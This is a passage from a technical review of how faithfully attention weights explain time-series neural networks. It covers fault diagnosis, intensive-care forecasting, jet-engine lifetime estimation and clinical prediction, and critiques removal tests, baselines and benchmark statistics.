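In *Multi-resolution perceiver-based residual attention for explainable fault diagnosis in power transmission systems*, Wani, Abinaya and colleagues (2026) tested attention in a classifier for faults in a simulated power grid. The network assigns each recording, which has 42 channels and 256 time steps, to one of seven fault types. Removing the 10% of time steps with the most attention lowered accuracy from 97.5% to 90.7%, while removing a random 10% lowered it to 93.5%, so the weights carry some information about which steps matter. But removing the 10% with the least attention lowered accuracy to 93.7%, almost as much as removing steps at random. With a good ranking, that removal would have been nearly harmless. It was harmful possibly because the network also computes the frequency spectrum of the whole recording and attaches it to the features at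 every time step, so a gap anywhere can disturb all of them.

The network in *CVTA* forecasts the next measurements of intensive-care patients instead of choosing a class. It stores each variable's latest value, the time since that measurement and the latest slope, then combines the variables using attention. Joshi and Hauskrecht tested the attention weights on data with 37 variables, using the removal method that Serrano and Smith applied to text. Setting the three highest weights to zero and rescaling the others raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, from about 0.002. Doing the same with the three lowest changed it by only about 0.00001. They conclude that the weights are faithful.

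The test's design produces much of this contrast. The weights sum to one, so the lowest three of 37 are usually close to zero, and removing them can hardly change anything. Removing the highest three also inflates the other weights, which are rescaled to sum to one. In one forecast of lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply, the top three variables held half of the attention, so rescaling would double every other weight. Some of the extra error may come from this distortion. Removing three random variables, or the top three by gradient, would have given a more demanding comparison.

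The average also hides large differences between variables. Removing the top three weights raised the error for blood oxygen saturation from 0.0015 to 0.200, but the error for troponin I, a marker of heart damage, rose only from 0.064 to 0.076.

The weights are also limited as an explanation of one patient's forecast because they don't depend on the measured values. Each variable has a fixed query, and its key depends only on whether it was measured and how long ago. The measured values enter only through the value vectors. Two patients with the same measurement schedule therefore get identical attention weights, even if one has normal lactate and the other a life-threatening level. Joshi and Hauskrecht discuss a patient with very high lactate, for whom the network gave bicarbonate a weight of 0.22, lactate itself 0.17 and breathing rate 0.11. They find these weights medically plausible,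 and they may well be right, but the weights would have been the same if all the readings had been normal.

The latest value also bypasses attention. In the same case, the forecast of 21.33 consists of the last reading, 16.96, plus 4.13 from attention over recent values and 0.24 from attention over slopes. The removal test shows that the weights affect the output, but it can't show which evidence favours a class, because the network has no classes and the squared error doesn't indicate whether a variable raised or lowered the forecast.

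Attention did worse in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, a study of jet engines by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026). Their networks estimate an engine's remaining useful life, in operating cycles, from 30 cycles of simulated sensor data. When the researchers set the top-ranked 20% of the values to zero, the estimate changed by an average of 12.6 cycles using the ranking from a transformer's last attention layer, compared with 35.8 using integrated gradients and 35.3 using occlusion.

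These figures come from different networks, since the researchers took attention weights from a transformer but applied integrated gradients and occlusion to an LSTM. The attention map also has only one weight per time step, which they copied to every sensor, so it cannot show which sensor was influential, as the other two methods can. Those two methods also used zeros as their baseline or replacement, the same value the test used. Without a random ranking, we cannot tell whether 12.6 cycles is better than chance. Integrated gradients on the same transformer, averaged over the sensors, would have been a fairer comparison. Nguyen and colleagues conclude from the experiment that attention weights should never be used to name a sensor, and this advice holds regardless of the numbers.

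The researchers also tested the maps' stability by adding a little noise to the input. The new maps had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the old ones for all three methods, so this check could not separate the better maps from the worse. Retraining changed the maps more, with a correlation between two LSTMs with different random starts of 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion.

### Forecasting known events

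Two other forecasting studies compared attention with the known positions of events, with conflicting results for PatchTST, a transformer that cuts each series into short patches. *Why Attention Fails* (2025) uses artificial series in which each event determines the next one by a fixed rule. A good forecaster would attend to the most recent event, but PatchTST neither learned the rule nor focused on the patches that contained events. In other experiments in the paper, forecasting networks did not need attention weights that depend on the input, so such weights can hardly explain a forecast.

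In *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention* (2025), PatchTST's attention roughly matched the important time points in synthetic data, although its forecasts were not very accurate. The attention map of another transformer, iTransformer, did not match them. This is unsurprising because iTransformer turns each whole variable into one token, so its weights connect variables rather than time points. Integrated gradients identified the important inputs to iTransformer much better than its attention did. A network can therefore use the right stretch of a series even when its attention weights don't show it.

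### Gradient-weighted attention on hospital records

The most favourable evidence is for attention weights multiplied by the gradient of the class score. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared this method with five others on MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records. The tasks were to predict death, diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) and length of stay. For each task, they trained a transformer, a recurrent network called StageNet, and StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet.

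Their measure of faithfulness combines two removal tests. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability after removing the inputs that a map marks as relevant, and it should be high. Sufficiency is the drop after removing the inputs that the map marks as irrelevant, and it should be low. The combined score is

$$\text{comprehensiveness} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency}).$$

Suppose a network predicts death with a probability of 0.8. If the probability falls to 0.3 without the relevant inputs and to 0.7 without the irrelevant ones, comprehensiveness is 0.5, sufficiency is 0.1 and the score is 0.45.

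Fan and colleagues then counted how often each method had the higher score. There are nine combinations of network and task, but gradient-weighted attention applies only to the six where the network has attention. In the table, DeepLIFT and GIM are gradient-based methods, and GIM includes corrections designed for transformers.

| Method | Wins against a random map | Wins against integrated gradients | Wins against gradient-weighted attention |
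|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | | 2 of 6 |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 6 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |

Fan and colleagues call gradient-weighted attention the most faithful method across models and tasks, but its lead over integrated gradients is slight. If the two were equally good, gradient-weighted attention would still win at least four of six comparisons about a third of the time. Counting wins also ignores how large each win was, and Fan and colleagues note that integrated gradients was close behind whenever it was not first.

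The difference in speed is much clearer. Gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, which needed 50 steps per explanation. Fan and colleagues estimate that LIME would take 64 hours and SHAP 300 hours to explain the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality task.

DeepLIFT did worse than the random map in three combinations, all with attention-based networks. A likely reason is self-repair, in which the softmax raises the other attention weights when one falls. Redundant evidence can then hide the effect of the change, as it does with occlusion.

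The benchmark did not include raw attention weights, so it supports the combination of attention and gradient but does not show how much the attention contributes.

Gradient-weighted attention needs an attention layer, so Fan and colleagues also checked whether adding one to StageNet reduced its accuracy. In the table, PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Network | Death, PR-AUC | Ketoacidosis, PR-AUC | Ketoacidosis, F1 | Length of stay, accuracy |
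|---|---|---|---|---|
| StageNet | 0.687 | 0.079 | 0.168 | 0.586 |
| StageAttn | 0.696 | 0.078 | 0.057 | 0.582 |
| Transformer | 0.613 | 0.108 | 0.094 | 0.243 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the added layer does no harm, and most of the figures support this. However, the F1 score for ketoacidosis fell by two thirds. F1 depends on the probability threshold for predicting the disease, so a different threshold might recover the loss. The full transformer was far less accurate on length of stay, and they suspect that its poor training on this task also explains why gradient-weighted attention did badly there.

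The ketoacidosis results also come almost entirely from one class, patients without the disease. The reported accuracy and F1 scores imply that at most about 0.34% of the cases were positive. Fan and colleagues explained roughly 1,000 randomly chosen cases per task, which would include three or four patients with the disease. For the mortality task, the same calculation implies that between 3% and 7% of patients died. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* found that a removal test can work for one class and fail for another. In this benchmark, a failure among the patients who fell ill or died would barely affect the average.

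### Attention with a neutral reference

Integrated gradients can also follow a path through the attention weights instead of the input. If $A$ is the attention matrix and $F$ the network's output, the importance of each weight is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(A) = A \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A}\, d\alpha .$$

Gradient-weighted attention uses the gradient only at the actual attention weights, whereas this formula averages the gradient as the weights increase from zero to their actual values. The resulting values add up to $F(A) - F(0)$, so their meaning depends on the model's output when all attention weights are zero.

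Ouyang, Chen and Epps (2026), in *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection*, point out that $F(0)$ is rarely neutral in an ordinary transformer. The usual procedure sets one head to zero while the others stay active, and skip connections carry information around the attention layer. Suppose a network gives two recordings a probability of 0.9 each, but without attention it gives the first 0.8 and the second 0.4. The importance values then add up to 0.1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, although the full network's prediction is the same for both.

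They solve this by building a network with a single head and no skip connection around the attention layer, so that its output no longer depends on the recording when attention is set to zero. Removing all heads at once would also solve the problem with multiple heads, without limiting the network to one, but the skip connection would still have to be removed.

The network detects when a person switches from one task to another, such as from reading to using a laptop. Ouyang and colleagues used about 12 hours of recordings, containing 725 transitions, from 11 people who wore glasses with eye cameras and motion sensors. They converted the signals into ten types of event, including blinks, rapid eye movements and periods with the head still. For each two-second window, the network receives the type, start time and duration of every event and returns the probability of a transition. Without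 attention, the output was 0.424, which Ouyang and colleagues consider neutral because it lies near the middle of the range.

In one window without a transition, a long period with the head still contributed −0.423, which lowered the output to 0.001. On average, such periods were the strongest evidence against a transition (−0.348), and the start of a head movement was the strongest evidence for one (0.286). Raw attention weights would be a poor guide here because the network computes them from the type and start time of events, and duration enters only through the value vectors.

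The finding also fits how the annotators labelled the data. They relied on visible behaviour, and people often raise their head when they change tasks, so the network may have learned the annotators' cue more than the change of task itself.

Ouyang and colleagues trained 165 networks, with 15 random starts for each of 11 divisions of the data. The agreement between the maps of single networks was 0.744, where 1 means identical maps. The average over all 165 had a reliability of 0.998, but averaging that many networks at that level of agreement practically guarantees such a figure. For someone who uses a single network, 0.744 is the relevant figure.

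To check the ranking of the event types, the researchers retrained the network on a few types at a time. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, was 0.909 with all ten types, 0.906 with the three head events and 0.891 with only the periods of stillness. It fell to 0.776 with the seven lowest-ranked types. The ranking clearly identifies informative events. But as with drXAI's selected channels, retraining cannot confirm what the original network used, and the test provides little evidence about the maps of individual windows. The study also has no ranking by raw attention for comparison.

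A matrix of zeros is a consistent but unrealistic reference. Softmax weights always sum to one, so neither the zeros nor any other point on the path before its end can occur in the network. Equal weights would be a more natural reference, but the output would then vary with the events in the window, and the values would again start from different levels.

### Classes that differ in frequency

Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *What about the Latent Space?*, asked what saliency maps show when no particular stretch of time distinguishes the classes. The article extends a workshop paper, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*, which tested integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, SHAP and LIME on LSTMs and convolutional networks. It adds two classifiers, one of them an LSTM with input-cell attention. In ordinary recurrent networks, gradients fade over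 time, which makes early inputs seem unimportant. Input-cell attention addresses this by giving the network direct access to earlier measurements at each step.

*What about the Latent Space?* tested explanation methods on ten synthetic datasets and on vibration recordings from machine bearings. In four of the synthetic datasets, a short pattern marks one class, and in the other six the classes differ in the frequency, phase or amplitude of a wave. The usual methods gave uninterpretable maps when the classes differed in a property of the whole wave. The paper describes the attention LSTM's results as consistently reliable and recommends such a model when other explanations remain uninformative.

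Part of the advantage may come from better classification. When the classes differed in phase, the ordinary LSTM had an accuracy of 52%, so its maps explained a network that did little better than chance. The attention LSTM reached 95%. On the short patterns, the attention LSTM reached 93%, compared with 85% for the ordinary LSTM and 62% for a plain convolutional network.

Even a faithful attention map can only mark time points, so it has the same problem with slow and fast waves as the time maps that Kechris and colleagues examined. Schröder and colleagues therefore list input-cell attention, along with integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, as a candidate for further development. They also suggest computing features such as frequency first and explaining those, or using counterfactual series. In their examples, the counterfactual method Native Guide showed the differences in amplitude and phase.

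### A second map of the same recording

These results justify using raw attention as a rough guide to the inputs a network draws on, provided that removing the high-attention inputs affects that network more than removing randomly chosen ones. They also support using gradient-weighted attention as a reasonable and fast way to explain the predicted class. They give much less support to claims about why the network chose that class over another.

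The wearable-sensor study has little need for a separate map for each class, because its network has a single output for two outcomes and the signed values already show evidence for one outcome over the other. The power-grid study classified seven fault types but measured only overall accuracy. Fan and colleagues measured only the probability of the predicted class. A method that produced the same map for every class could pass both of these tests, because neither requires more than one map per recording.

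There appears to be no published test of class-specific attention that requires the maps to differ between classes. Synthetic data would be enough for such a test. If class 1 contains patterns P and Q and class 2 contains only P, the maps for the two classes should agree on P and differ on Q. The test also needs a network whose score for class 1 falls when Q is removed and whose score for class 2 stays the same. Otherwise, the network has learned something other than the planted difference, and a faithful map would not show the expected result.
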